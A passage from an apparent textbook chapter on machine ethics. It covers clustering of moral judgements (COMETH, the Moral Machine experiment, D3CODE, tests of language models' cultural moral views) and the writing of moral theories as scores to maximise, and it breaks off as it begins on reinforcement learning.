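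The choice of units amounts to a moral weighting. One death moves a case as far as one broken promise does if the table lists deaths singly, but it takes ten deaths if the table lists them in tens. Few people would defend either weighting if it were stated openly, but whoever fills in the table has to pick one, probably for convenience.

The usual remedy is to standardise, which means dividing each feature by its standard deviation so that they all vary equally. On the four cases, this gives {A, B} and {C, D} again. But the weight of a death then depends on which other cases are in the collection. If someone adds an earthquake that killed thousands, the deaths in case D will hardly count.

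k-means can also miss the best split. With deaths in tens and A and B as the starting centres, C and D both join B. The second centre moves to (1, 0.67, 0.17), every case is already nearest to its own centre, and the procedure stops at {A} and {B, C, D}. Starting from A and D leads to the better split. People therefore usually run k-means from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest J.

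### Three demands that no method can meet

A better method is unlikely to remove the need for such choices. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) proved that no clustering method can satisfy three simple demands at once. Scale invariance requires the groups to stay the same when every distance is multiplied by the same number, as in converting miles to kilometres. Richness requires that every possible grouping be the answer for some set of distances. Consistency requires the groups to stay the same when distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow.

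A method that joins any two cases less than 1 apart violates scale invariance, because changing the unit changes which pairs are that close. k-means with k set to two violates richness, because it can never return one group or four. Joining cases whose distance is less than a tenth of the largest distance in the data avoids both problems but violates consistency. If one group moves very far from the rest, the largest distance grows and the cut-off grows with it, so two other groups that were separate may merge.

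Clustering is still useful despite the theorem. When data fall into tight, widely separated clumps, most methods find the same groups. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which demand to give up, and that choice can't be made from the data alone. Scale invariance covers only changes that multiply every distance by the same factor. Counting deaths in tens rescales one feature and leaves the others alone, so it can change the groups that any reasonable method finds.

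### COMETH: grouping scenarios by people's reactions

Two acts can also be compared by how similarly people react to them. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) built a system called COMETH on this idea in *Morality is Contextual*. They wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and taking part in an illegal protest. They then asked 101 people, most of them French or Spanish, to judge 50 scenarios each by blaming the action, supporting it or doing neither. Each scenario received about 17 judgements.

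In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The published percentages are consistent with 17 respondents, of whom three blamed the farmer, four were neutral and ten supported him.

COMETH starts by sorting the scenarios by action. A language model reduces each one to a phrase such as "shoots a stranger", another program turns the phrase into a list of numbers, and k-means sorts the lists into six groups. Morlat and colleagues compared these groups with the six intended actions using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for chance agreement. The best score was 0.90. Running k-means on the full scenarios instead of the phrases gave 0.98, so the phrases were unnecessary for such uniformly worded material. Both scores depend on telling k-means that there are six actions, and without that number the program found between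 7 and 14.

The next step divides the scenarios for each action into what the team calls moral contexts. COMETH takes the scenarios one at a time and compares the spread of judgements p with the average spread q of each existing group, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ p(r) · log(p(r)/q(r))

The sum runs over the three responses r. D is zero when the two spreads are identical and grows the more they differ. The scenario joins the group with the smallest D if that value is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new group. COMETH also merges groups that have become very similar.

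The farmer's scenario is in a group whose average is 8 per cent blame, 33 per cent neutral and 59 per cent support. The scenario's own figures are 18, 24 and 59 per cent, so D is about 0.06, well below the threshold. Each of the six actions has between four and six groups, making 32 in all.

Some of these groups may be due to chance in who answered. Morlat and colleagues chose the threshold using artificial samples of 1,000 judgements, whereas a real scenario had about 17. Even if opinion in the whole population matched a group's average exactly, a sample of 17 people judging a scenario would give a D above 0.12 about one time in eight, by a standard approximation. Chance matters even more for a group in which nobody has expressed blame, because a single person's blame is enough to put the next scenario in a new group.

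The team also tried k-means at this step. It found only two to four groups per action, often grouping scenarios that 40 per cent of people considered immoral with ones that 80 per cent did. Its groups changed noticeably with different random starts, while COMETH's finer groups stayed much the same when the scenarios arrived in a different order. But COMETH's groups were no better at matching the most common response to each scenario, with both methods averaging about 90 per cent.

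### Predicting the response to a new scenario

The 90 per cent figure applies when COMETH already has people's judgements of the scenario. For a new scenario it has only a description, so a language model, instructed to avoid moral words, lists five features for each group, such as "armed attacker", "rural barn" and "late at night". The model marks each feature as present or absent in each scenario, and COMETH learns how strongly each feature predicts each group. It then chooses the highest-scoring group and returns that group's most common response.

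For the farmer, the correct group scored 1.02 and the runner-up 0.74. Converting all five scores to probabilities with COMETH's formula gives the correct group about 38 per cent and the runner-up 28 per cent. The final answer, "support", leaves out this uncertainty and the seven people who did not support him, just as the majority labels behind Delphi leave out disagreement recorded at an earlier step.

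COMETH's predictions matched the most common human response for about 60 per cent of scenarios, compared with about 30 per cent when Morlat and colleagues asked the same language models directly for a judgement. The models were small or medium-sized, and part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format. One model, Llama 8B, failed to give one of the three permitted answers in 20 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt.

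The largest model, Qwen 80B, always answered in the right format, so it allows a fairer comparison. It matched people in 44 to 46 per cent of cases when asked directly and in 57 to 63 per cent as part of COMETH. COMETH did much better on euthanasia, stealing and killing to protect, but asking Qwen directly worked better on protest and both kinds of lying. COMETH had also learned from judgements by the same 101 people, whereas Qwen alone had to predict the views of this mostly French and Spanish group without those judgements.

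The results depended heavily on the choice of features. When the team replaced the language model's features with their own, agreement rose to 94 per cent for illegal protests but was only 20 per cent for self-interested lies. The language model had chosen its features after seeing the groups, and "rural barn" seems to come from the farmer's own scenario. If so, the test scenarios helped to shape the features that COMETH used to classify them, and the 60 per cent would be somewhat inflated.

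### Whether a moral context explains anything

Morlat and colleagues want COMETH to explain moral judgements as well as predict them, but the groups alone cannot explain them. The farmer's scenario belongs to its group because most people supported him and few blamed him, so its membership can't explain why they did. Similarly, a school that sorts its pupils by exam marks cannot explain a girl's high mark by saying that she is in the top set.

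The features could explain more, since they describe the situation rather than people's reactions to it. For euthanasia, "explicit consent only" is associated with a group in which most people expressed support, and many people would give consent as a reason. But a feature, such as the barn in the farmer's case, can predict people's response to a shooting without being their reason for it. To find out which features matter, one would have to change them one at a time, for example by moving the farmer's shooting to a city flat or to midday, and ask people again.

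The language model can also get the features wrong. It marked "armed attacker" as present in the farmer's case, although the scenario includes only a stranger walking towards the barn. Perhaps people who supported the farmer imagined an attacker too. If so, they disagreed with the others more about the facts than about when shooting is justified. Counting responses doesn't reveal which kind of disagreement it was.

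Scenarios that draw similar responses may also have little in common morally. One of COMETH's groups contains a father who steals food for his starving children and a soldier who takes rations from an enemy camp for his platoon. Someone might support the father because children's lives matter more than property, and the soldier because the ordinary rules of property do not apply between armies. The two scenarios would still be grouped together if they drew similar proportions of blame and support.

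A count of responses also doesn't record who gave them. If ten out of 17 people support each of two acts, the supporters may be the same ten people, with a shared outlook, or two groups with almost opposite outlooks. To tell which, one has to group the people by their responses.

### How the Moral Machine experiment grouped countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues grouped whole countries in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Visitors to their website saw a driverless car about to crash and chose which of two sets of characters it should spare. The scenarios varied nine factors: whether the car swerved, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, their number, sex, age, fitness and social status, and whether they were people or pets. The decisions came from 233 countries and territories.

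For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over the scenarios' other features. Worldwide, for example, people spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. The researchers repeated the calculation for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, which gave every country nine numbers, one per factor. They then standardised these numbers.

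They then used Ward's method, a relative of k-means. It begins with every country in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to J. If two groups have n and m members and their centres are a distance d apart, merging them adds

nm/(n + m) × d²

The result is a tree that runs from 130 separate countries to one group containing them all. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the clusters, of which Awad and colleagues identified three.

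| Cluster | Typical members | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Its preference for people over pets was stronger than the Southern cluster's |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preferences for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and territories with French influence | Stronger preferences for the young, women, the fit and people of high status, and a weaker one for people over pets |

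These are differences of degree, so a cluster with a below-average preference for the young may still prefer them to the old. Standardising makes the differences look bigger by stretching all nine preferences to the same spread across countries, however much each varied. It also makes a difference over swerving count as much as an equally unusual difference over how many people die. Standardising is therefore a choice about weights, as it was with the promise cases, though a natural one when there is no agreed alternative.

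Each country also counts once, although the number of participants per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so the averages for the smallest samples are much less reliable. Participants were volunteers who found the website, and they may have differed from their compatriots. Grouping countries assumes that a national average is a reasonable summary of a country's people.

Evidence suggests that the clusters are more than an artefact of the method. They broadly match an existing cultural map of the world based on separate surveys. Countries that differed more from the United States culturally also tended to differ more from it in their choices in the experiment, with a correlation of 0.49. The same clusters appeared among participants who looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translation is an unlikely cause.

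Critics object to the questions more than to the statistics. *Do androids dream of being good people?* cites the complaint that the experiment invites people to judge others by outward signs of social value. The Southern cluster's strong preference for fit characters could appear only because the designers chose fitness as one of the nine factors. But if people do hold such a preference, it seems better for car regulators to know about it.

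### Groups of people that cross borders

Almost half a million participants in the Moral Machine experiment also gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religious views. None of these made much difference to their choices. People within a country may still disagree with each other for reasons that such questions do not reveal.

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated how offensive 40 English-language social media comments were and filled in a questionnaire about their values. The questionnaire gave each person a score from 1 to 5 for how much they cared about each of six things: equality, reward in proportion to merit, authority, loyalty, purity and avoiding harm.

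The team ran k-means on these scores and chose the number of groups with the elbow method, which increases k until J no longer falls steeply. This gave six groups. The number of people in each group differed by region, but the groups did not coincide with the regions. In the Moral Machine analysis, people from the same country could not fall into different groups, because the researchers had averaged over the people in each country before clustering.

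D3CODE also avoids the circularity in COMETH. It groups people by their answers to general statements, such as that everyone should try to comfort people going through something hard, rather than by their ratings of how offensive the comments are. If one group then finds more of the comments offensive, its members' values might explain why.

The scores may partly measure a tendency to agree with any statement, though. The group that agreed most with all six kinds of statement may include both people with this tendency and people who care deeply about everything on the questionnaire. All the participants also described themselves as fluent in English, so the sample is less informative about most people in, for example, Egypt or Brazil.

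### Whether language models reproduce the country groups

If countries fall into moral groups, a language model might learn those groups from its training text. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) put 6,500 Moral Machine dilemmas to several models in ten languages. None reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. But the test treated each language as a culture, and languages match the clusters poorly. Spanish was the only Southern language, and French counted as Western although France belongs to the Southern cluster.

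Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, named the countries instead. They used two international surveys on subjects such as divorce, euthanasia and bribery. For each country and subject, they compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences, such as that in the United States abortion is "always justifiable" or "never justifiable". They then ran k-means separately on the survey answers and the models' scores, which gave two groupings of the same countries.

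The groupings had little in common. In 30 comparisons, covering five models, two surveys and three selections of subjects, the highest adjusted Rand index was 0.291 and the rest were 0.131 or lower. The small version of Qwen that produced the highest index scored slightly below zero on the other survey. The models also made countries look too similar. On the larger survey, their scores varied less than a third as much between countries as people's answers did.

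All the models in this test had fewer than a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the results are almost no guide to the systems people use now. The survey groups may also be slightly inaccurate, because the researchers entered missing answers as 0 on a scale that runs from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10. This makes a country look stricter the more of its people decline to answer.

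*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test in which larger models did better. The scores of GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.68 with one survey's answers. Almost everyone condemns stealing and many people accept divorce, so a model that gave every country the same answers could still correlate well with the survey. The figure therefore doesn't show that the model captured how countries differ. The paper groups the models by how similar their answers are but doesn't report how well the models group the countries.

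### Disagreement that an average hides

Clustering people is useful where an average would mislead. If 100 people divide 60 to 40 on each of five cases, the percentages do not show whether the same 40 people dissent every time. Nor does anything calculated from those percentages, such as a single reward that averages everyone's preferences.

k-means can reveal it. Code each person's verdicts as five zeros and ones. With everyone in one group, J is 100 × 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 120. If the same 40 people always dissent, dividing the 100 into two groups brings J down to zero. If the dissenters on each case are unrelated to those on the others, any two groups leave most of the 120. The test works only if the same people judge the same cases. COMETH's participants judged six separate sets of 50 scenarios, so one could run it within each set but not across all 300.

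Clustering can also draw attention to a distinction that nobody had thought to make. Awad and colleagues gave their program no information about colonial history, but it grouped France with territories once under French rule. Someone still has to work out what, if anything, the members of such a group have in common. k-means will divide any data into as many groups as the user requests, even if the data are pure noise. Morlat and colleagues tested COMETH for this problem by giving it noisy samples from a single distribution of opinions, and it correctly formed only one group.

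### Minorities, individuals and the question of who is right

A clustering program cannot rank the moral views it finds. *Do androids dream of being good people?* asks whether a survey like the Moral Machine should exclude sadists, and points out that anyone who excludes them has made a moral judgement before collecting any data. If the survey included enough sadists, clustering would return them as one more group, with a centre and a list of members like the others.

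The same is true of groups that nobody would want to exclude. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by age in unavoidable accidents, while participants in the Moral Machine experiment strongly preferred to spare the young. Awad and colleagues argue only that governments should be ready to explain themselves if they don't follow the public here. Clustering people by their views cannot establish whether widespread agreement gives a view any moral authority.

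Clustering may miss small minorities. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 have a distinctive outlook, the formula for merging groups shows that separating them from the other 950 lowers J by 47.5d², where d is the distance between the centres of the two resulting groups. Dividing the 1,000 into two equal halves lowers J by 250d². Separating the minority therefore lowers J more only if the minority's centre is at least about 2.3 times as far from the centre of the other 950 as the centres of the two halves are from each other. Otherwise the program puts the minority's members into larger groups whose centres do not represent them.

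In D3CODE, 41 of the 4,309 participants chose a gender category other than man or woman. The researchers set no recruitment target for them because collecting that information is unsafe in many countries. If these 41 people shared a view of what is offensive, six large clusters would be unlikely to show it. Researchers can look at a small group separately if they already know it might matter, but then they are not relying on clustering to find it.

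Groups become riskier when someone uses them to make decisions about individuals. Suppose a manufacturer programmed its cars to follow the average preferences of the local cluster. A woman in Japan who thought that cars should always protect children would then get a car that followed the Eastern average, which has a weaker preference for the young. Grouping people by their own values, as Davani and colleagues did, would suit her better than grouping them by country, but her car would still follow an average, that of the people whose values are closest to hers.

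Her answers also record what she thought on a particular day. If she talks the matter over with a friend and changes her mind, her new answers may be closer to a different cluster centre. The distances will be the same whether the friend gave her a good reason or wore her down.

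## Optimisation: which moral views can be written as maximising something

An optimiser needs a score that ranks its options, which clustering cannot provide because it finds groups without ranking them. In utilitarianism that score is total well-being, so the early program Jeremy needed little more than a formula and its user's estimates.

Other moral views don't include a score, but a programmer can invent one. Suppose the score counts only deaths, at −1 each. Keeping a promise and breaking it for no benefit then both score 0, although breaking it is wrong in case B. Subtracting half a point for a broken promise fixes this.

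| Case | Keeping the promise | Breaking the promise | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: nothing else is at stake | 0 | −0.5 | Keep |
| C: breaking it saves one life | −1 | −0.5 | Break |
| D: breaking it saves one life and costs five | −1 | −5.5 | Keep |

The first row also covers case A, in which the agent keeps the promise. The new score therefore gives the right verdict in all four cases, and it would do so with any other penalty between 0 and 1.

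Philosophers use "consequentialising" to mean rewriting a moral theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome while keeping all its verdicts. James Dreier's recipe, quoted in Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), is to take the features of an act that are relevant under the theory and build them into the consequences. This requires a broad idea of an outcome. Utilitarians tend to count only what an act causes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, such as the fact that the agent broke a promise.

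### A constraint against killing

A side constraint is a prohibition that holds even when breaking it would bring about more good. Suppose someone believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong, however many lives it would save. One could try the score

u = lives saved − w × people killed

With w = 1,000, killing one person to save 1,001 scores 1, which is better than doing nothing. A larger w only raises the number of lives needed, so no finite w makes the prohibition absolute. Hooker and Kim's objection about the innocent manager relied on the same fact. A finite w does suit the more moderate view that killing is wrong unless it saves a very large number of lives.

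An infinite w rules out killing whatever the benefits, but it causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. The standard way to score an uncertain act is by its expected score, which is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with an example from Frank Jackson. A doctor can relieve a patient's skin complaint with drug A. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If relief scores 90, a cure 100 and death −100, then A has an expected score of 90, while B and C each have 0. The doctor should prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug.

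If killing scores minus infinity, any action with a nonzero chance of killing someone also has an expected score of minus infinity. Driving a friend to the airport carries a slight risk of killing a pedestrian, so it would score the same as murder.

Lexical priority avoids infinite numbers. It compares options by killings first and uses lives saved only to break ties, as a dictionary looks at the second letter of two words only if the first is the same. This works well when the agent knows what each act will do. Under risk, the natural extension is to compare the chances of killing first. Here are three options under each method:

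| Option | Lives saved | Chance of killing someone | Expected score, w = 1,000 | Expected score, infinite w | Lexical rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 1 in a million | −0.001 | −∞ | First |
| Drive ten patients to hospital | 10 | 2 in a million | 9.998 | −∞ | Second |
| Kill one person to save 2,000 | 2,000 | Certain | 1,000 | −∞ | Third |

Someone who believes in the constraint would presumably want the drive to come first and the killing last. The finite weight puts the killing first, and the infinite weight gives no ranking. Lexical priority ranks staying at home above the drive, because it counts an extra one-in-a-million chance of killing someone for more than ten lives. Two real options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so under lexical priority the number of lives saved would almost never matter.

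### Risk thresholds and a ceiling on benefits

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers two other ways to apply an absolute prohibition under risk. The prohibition could apply only when the agent is certain to break it, but almost nothing is certain, so it would hardly ever apply. Or it could apply only when the risk is above some threshold, such as a 10 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, and good enough consequences could justify smaller risks.

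Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found a problem with thresholds. Two skiers on different slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper can stop them only by shooting them. Suppose it is right to shoot a skier who is doing this deliberately, but never one who is doing it by accident. If each skier has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent, each shot is below the threshold. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent, which is above it, so the sniper may shoot either skier but apparently not both. If the rule judged each shot separately, the sniper could kill both with two bullets but not with a single bullet that hit them both.

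One response, which Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), is to apply the threshold to each possible victim separately. That permits both shots. Huemer objects with a soldier who can end a war in any of three ways:

- shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian
- bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10 per cent chance that they are all innocent civilians
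- have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent civilians

With a threshold of 10 per cent per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city, because no particular inhabitant has more than a 10 per cent chance of dying. It is hard to see how a defender of individual rights could accept this.

A more promising solution puts a ceiling on the value of saving lives. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can deal with risk using ordinary expected scores. Suppose that saving n lives scores 100n/(n + 50), which approaches 100 but never reaches it, and that each killing scores −1,000. Driving the ten patients to hospital then scores 16.7, staying at home scores just below zero, and killing one person to save 2,000 scores about −902. A believer in the constraint would rank the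 options in this order. With these scores, no benefit can justify a risk of killing above 10 per cent, but large enough benefits can justify smaller risks.

The ceiling has odd effects of its own. Saving 2,000 people for certain scores 97.6, while a 95 per cent chance of saving two million scores only 95. If each skier has a 1.5 per cent chance of being innocent, shooting one of them scores 1.7 but shooting both scores −1.4. An optimiser would therefore shoot one skier and let the other's avalanche kill ten people, although the two groups at risk are exactly alike.

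Huemer would give up absolute prohibitions and use finite weights multiplied by probabilities. This avoids the problem with the skiers, because two separate risks add up. So the score that copes best with risk also permits killing when enough lives are at stake. Many people also believe that a reckless driver who luckily hits nobody has still wronged the people on the pavement. No expected score can capture this, because the value it gives an outcome cannot depend on how likely a worse one was.

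### Brown's three conditions

Some moral views cannot be written as maximising something, even when the agent knows exactly what each act would lead to. To find out which, Brown defines consequentialism so that restating a moral view in consequentialist terms is as easy as he thinks it can reasonably be. Under his definition, "the good" means whatever people ought to maximise, and a theory of the good has to give the right verdicts but doesn't have to explain them.

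His model describes a choice by an agent *i* and a finite set *A* of options, each of which leads to one complete outcome. A moral view determines Rᵢ(A), the options in *A* that agent *i* may choose. A complete ranking compares every pair of outcomes, so that one is better or they are equally good, and it never goes round in a circle. A view is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking for which Rᵢ(A) always consists of the top-ranked options in *A* and no others. Brown proves that a view meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

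- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A), so any two agents with the same options may choose the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty, so at least one option is always permissible.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is wrong in one situation, y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

Maximising a single ranking satisfies all three. To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking from choices between two options, counting y as at least as good as x if y is permissible when x is the only alternative. At least one of the two is always permissible, so the ranking covers every pair.

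He then has to show that the pairwise comparisons form a consistent ranking. Suppose y is permissible against x, and z is permissible against y, but z is wrong against x. When all three are available, dominance makes z wrong because x is present. Then y must also be wrong, because if y were permissible while z was wrong, dominance would make z wrong against y, contrary to the assumption. The same reasoning applied to x and y makes x wrong. No option is then permissible, which contradicts the condition on dilemmas. A similar argument shows that the ranking gives the right verdicts for larger sets of options, and agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

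Familiar moral views violate each condition. A side constraint on breaking promises violates agent neutrality, because it tells each person not to break their own. Imagine that Abe and Bert each have to choose between the same two outcomes:

| Outcome | May Abe choose it? | May Bert choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bert breaks a promise and Abe does not | Yes | No |
| Abe breaks a promise and Bert does not | No | Yes |

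If Abe's choice shows that the first outcome is better, Bert's shows that it is worse. Brown admits that two people may never face exactly the same set of outcomes, and that a model limited to realistic choices might avoid the conflict.

A view with several absolute prohibitions can produce moral dilemmas. Suppose that breaking a promise is always wrong and Abe has carelessly promised to be in two cities at once.

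| Option | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Keep the promise to Bert and break the one to Carl | Wrong |
| Keep the promise to Carl and break the one to Bert | Wrong |

A complete ranking of a finite set always has at least one option at the top, so it cannot make both acts wrong.

Dominance rules out satisficing, the view that a good enough act can be permissible even if it isn't the best. In Brown's example, an act is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. The agent can always choose w₁ or w₂, but the third option varies.

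| Option | Well-being | Verdict if the third option is w₃ | Verdict if the third option is w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100 | Permissible | Permissible |
| w₂ | 80 | Wrong | Permissible |
| w₃ | 120 | Permissible | Not available |
| w₄ | 60 | Not available | Wrong |

If w₃ is available, an act must produce at least 96 to be permissible, so w₁ is permissible and w₂ is wrong. If w₄ replaces w₃, the minimum drops to 80 and w₂ becomes permissible, although w₁ is still available. No single ranking of outcomes gives both sets of verdicts.

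### Letting the score depend on the agent

Many consequentialisers reject agent neutrality, the requirement that everyone maximise the same score. Suppose Abe could stop Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise by breaking one of his own. If every broken promise loses one point, breaking his promise scores −1 and keeping it scores −2, so he should break it. Most people would say he should keep it. To get that result, Abe's score can subtract ten points for his own broken promise and one for anyone else's, so that breaking his promise scores −10 and keeping it still scores −2. Bert's score would subtract ten points for Bert's broken promises instead.

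Douglas Portmore defends this kind of ranking by arguing that people have a special responsibility for their own acts, so Abe ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word. Dreier points out that it seems fitting for parents to care more about their own children's safety than about other children's. Mark Schroeder objects that "best relative to Abe" is a philosopher's invention. He thinks consequentialism originally appealed to people because of the ordinary idea of a better outcome, which the new phrase doesn't capture.

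Brown objects on more technical grounds that a ranking that includes the agent has to compare outcomes for Abe with outcomes for Bert, although these comparisons make no difference to what either of them may do. Many rankings therefore produce the same verdicts, and no one of them is "the" good. This matters to a philosopher who wants to say that everyone ought to maximise the same thing, but hardly to a programmer, who only needs a score that works for one machine.

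Even a score that depends on the agent may not capture a constraint against breaking promises. Suppose Abe can avoid breaking two promises next week by breaking one today. If he loses ten points for each broken promise, he maximises his score by breaking today's. Someone who thinks the constraint still applies has to make the penalty depend on time, so that Abe loses more points for breaking one promise today than for breaking two next week. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder notes that people may find such claims about value hard to believe.

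Philosophers have also tried to avoid the other two conditions. Dreier thinks that any theory with dilemmas is implausible, so nobody needs to consequentialise it. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A, so that every option is worse than some other. Brown's definition excludes circular rankings, and a program that looks for the highest score would have nothing to find. Hard constraints can reproduce the verdict that no option is permissible more simply, because the program reports that there is no solution if they rule out every option.

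To accommodate satisficing, the score of an option could depend on the alternatives. A score that may depend on both the agent and the alternatives can match any view without dilemmas, since a programmer can give every permissible option 1 and every wrong one 0. But the programmer has to know all the verdicts in advance, so the optimiser contributes nothing. Scores are useful when they depend on a few things that someone can measure, and that restriction makes some moral views hard to fit. (The rewards used to train learning agents usually come with further restrictions.)

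### Two scores, or values that do not compare

Besides satisficing, another way to make morality less demanding is to use two rankings, which can make a heroic act, such as dying to save a stranger from a burning building, permissible but not required. Under a theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Schefflerian utilitarianism, an act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher than it on both. The first ranking counts only other people's well-being, and the second counts everyone's but gives the agent's ten times the usual weight. The rescue ranks higher on the first and staying outside ranks higher on the second, so both are permissible.

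The number ten is arbitrary, as the encyclopedia notes. But the theory can separate required rescues from heroic ones, because it takes the agent's sacrifice into account. A program can easily compute both measures and return every option that no other option beats on both, but it needs a further way to pick one of them. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar complains that several earlier attempts to apply decision theory to non-consequentialist ethics left out heroic acts and the freedom to do less than the best.

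Some values may not be comparable. For Sartre's student, perhaps neither staying with his mother nor joining the Free French was the better choice. A complete ranking would then have to make them equal. But if they were equal, any small improvement to one of them, such as a slightly safer route out of France, should make it the better choice, and it probably would not. Numbers can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An optimiser would nearly always find a small difference between the two options' scores and return the option with the higher score.

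One could drop the numbers and use an incomplete ranking, but then "maximise" can mean two things. It can require an option to be at least as good as every alternative, which makes both of the student's choices wrong, or it can require only that no alternative is better, which makes both permissible. Brown prefers the second meaning and defends it with the example of a tourist who has been promised one of the most impressive sights in Britain. If Salisbury Cathedral and Stonehenge are incomparable and nothing else is more impressive than either, the tourist who sees only the cathedral has no grounds for complaint.

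This second meaning violates dominance. If the student can stay, leave by the ordinary route or leave by the safer one, the ordinary route is wrong because the safer one is better, while staying is permissible. If the safer route closes, the ordinary one becomes permissible, although staying is still an option. Brown also shows that verdicts alone can't distinguish equal options from incomparable ones, since both options are permissible in either case. He concludes that allowing incomplete rankings is not an attractive way to define consequentialism. He may be right, but that gives the student no reason to believe his two choices are comparable.

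### Whether the right verdicts are enough

Dreier thinks that if a score gives the same verdicts as a moral theory in every possible case, the two are the same theory in different notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius is the same temperature as 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Schroeder replies that moral theories also explain why acts are right or wrong. A utilitarian and a Kantian might approve of the same acts, the utilitarian because the acts maximise well-being and the Kantian because they respect people as ends in themselves.

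Schroeder's main example is a theory described by Robert Nozick, on which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but may never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and a gain for one being can make up for a loss to another, while the constraint only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Schroeder argues that it is natural to call happiness "good" and to treat the constraint as something else, so combining them in a single measure hides a real difference between them.

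The difference affects how people might respond to wrongdoing. Schroeder describes "better-but-wrong" acts, such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes, which are wrong even though their results may be better than those of any permissible act. In a single ranking, such an act can come no higher than just below the worst permissible act, next to giving slightly too little to charity, but the two acts may call for different responses from the people they affect. An optimiser with a separate constraint avoids this problem because it can record both that an option scored highest and that the constraint excluded it.

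Choosing a format can also influence what people put into it. Schroeder takes an example from health economics, where researchers add up years of healthy life lost to illness and disability. Christopher Murray, who helped develop this measure, discussed evidence that most people also care how health is distributed, but left distribution out because opinions about it conflicted. Economists know how to give extra weight to people who are worse off, so the mathematics allowed for distribution, but the simple total was the default and changing it required a consensus.

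Critics also think that consequentialised theories give the wrong explanation even when they give the right verdict. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Christopher Howard argues that you should refuse because of the value of the person you would kill, whereas a ranking of outcomes relative to you seems to make your reason a wish to avoid being a killer. Consequentialisers can reply that you prefer the outcome in which you don't kill because you have a duty to respect that person. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it makes the ranking look like an unnecessary step between the duty and the act.

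Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, goes further and denies that the verdicts match. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee, but not for the reasons a decent customer would. A score that rewards paying rates the two customers equally. Aristotle would say that the gangster does what a just person would do but does not act justly, and Kant would say that he acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. Hurley argues that these are verdicts about what the gangster does, and that the score doesn't capture them.

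A consequentialiser could include the motive in the outcome, so that the best outcome is one in which the customer pays for the right reasons. Hurley answers that the ranking then only repeats Aristotle's or Kant's theory. Anyone who keeps a promise brings about the outcome in which they keep it, but they don't necessarily keep it in order to produce that outcome.

His argument depends on treating "he did not act justly" as a verdict on the act. Many philosophers would call it a judgement of the gangster's character, which a score for acts need not include. But the gangster's reasons also affect what he will do next. Hurley points out that the gangster might leave without paying if he learned that the security camera was broken, or keep the extra money if the barista gave him too much change.

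Dreier's comparison with temperature scales is weaker for machines, because it applies only if two theories agree in every possible case, and programmers can check only a limited number. A score that penalises broken promises and one that penalises being caught breaking them could agree in every test where someone is watching. To choose between them, the programmer needs to know why breaking a promise is wrong.

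## Agents trained to maximise a moral reward

An optimiser can compare its options directly only if their outcomes are known. When they are not, a reinforcement learning agent can learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, which its designers define in a reward function. The designers must build any moral aim into that function or into something added to it.

### Learning by trial and error

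At each step the agent is in a state, which consists of whatever the program records about the situation. The agent takes an action, receives a number as its reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is

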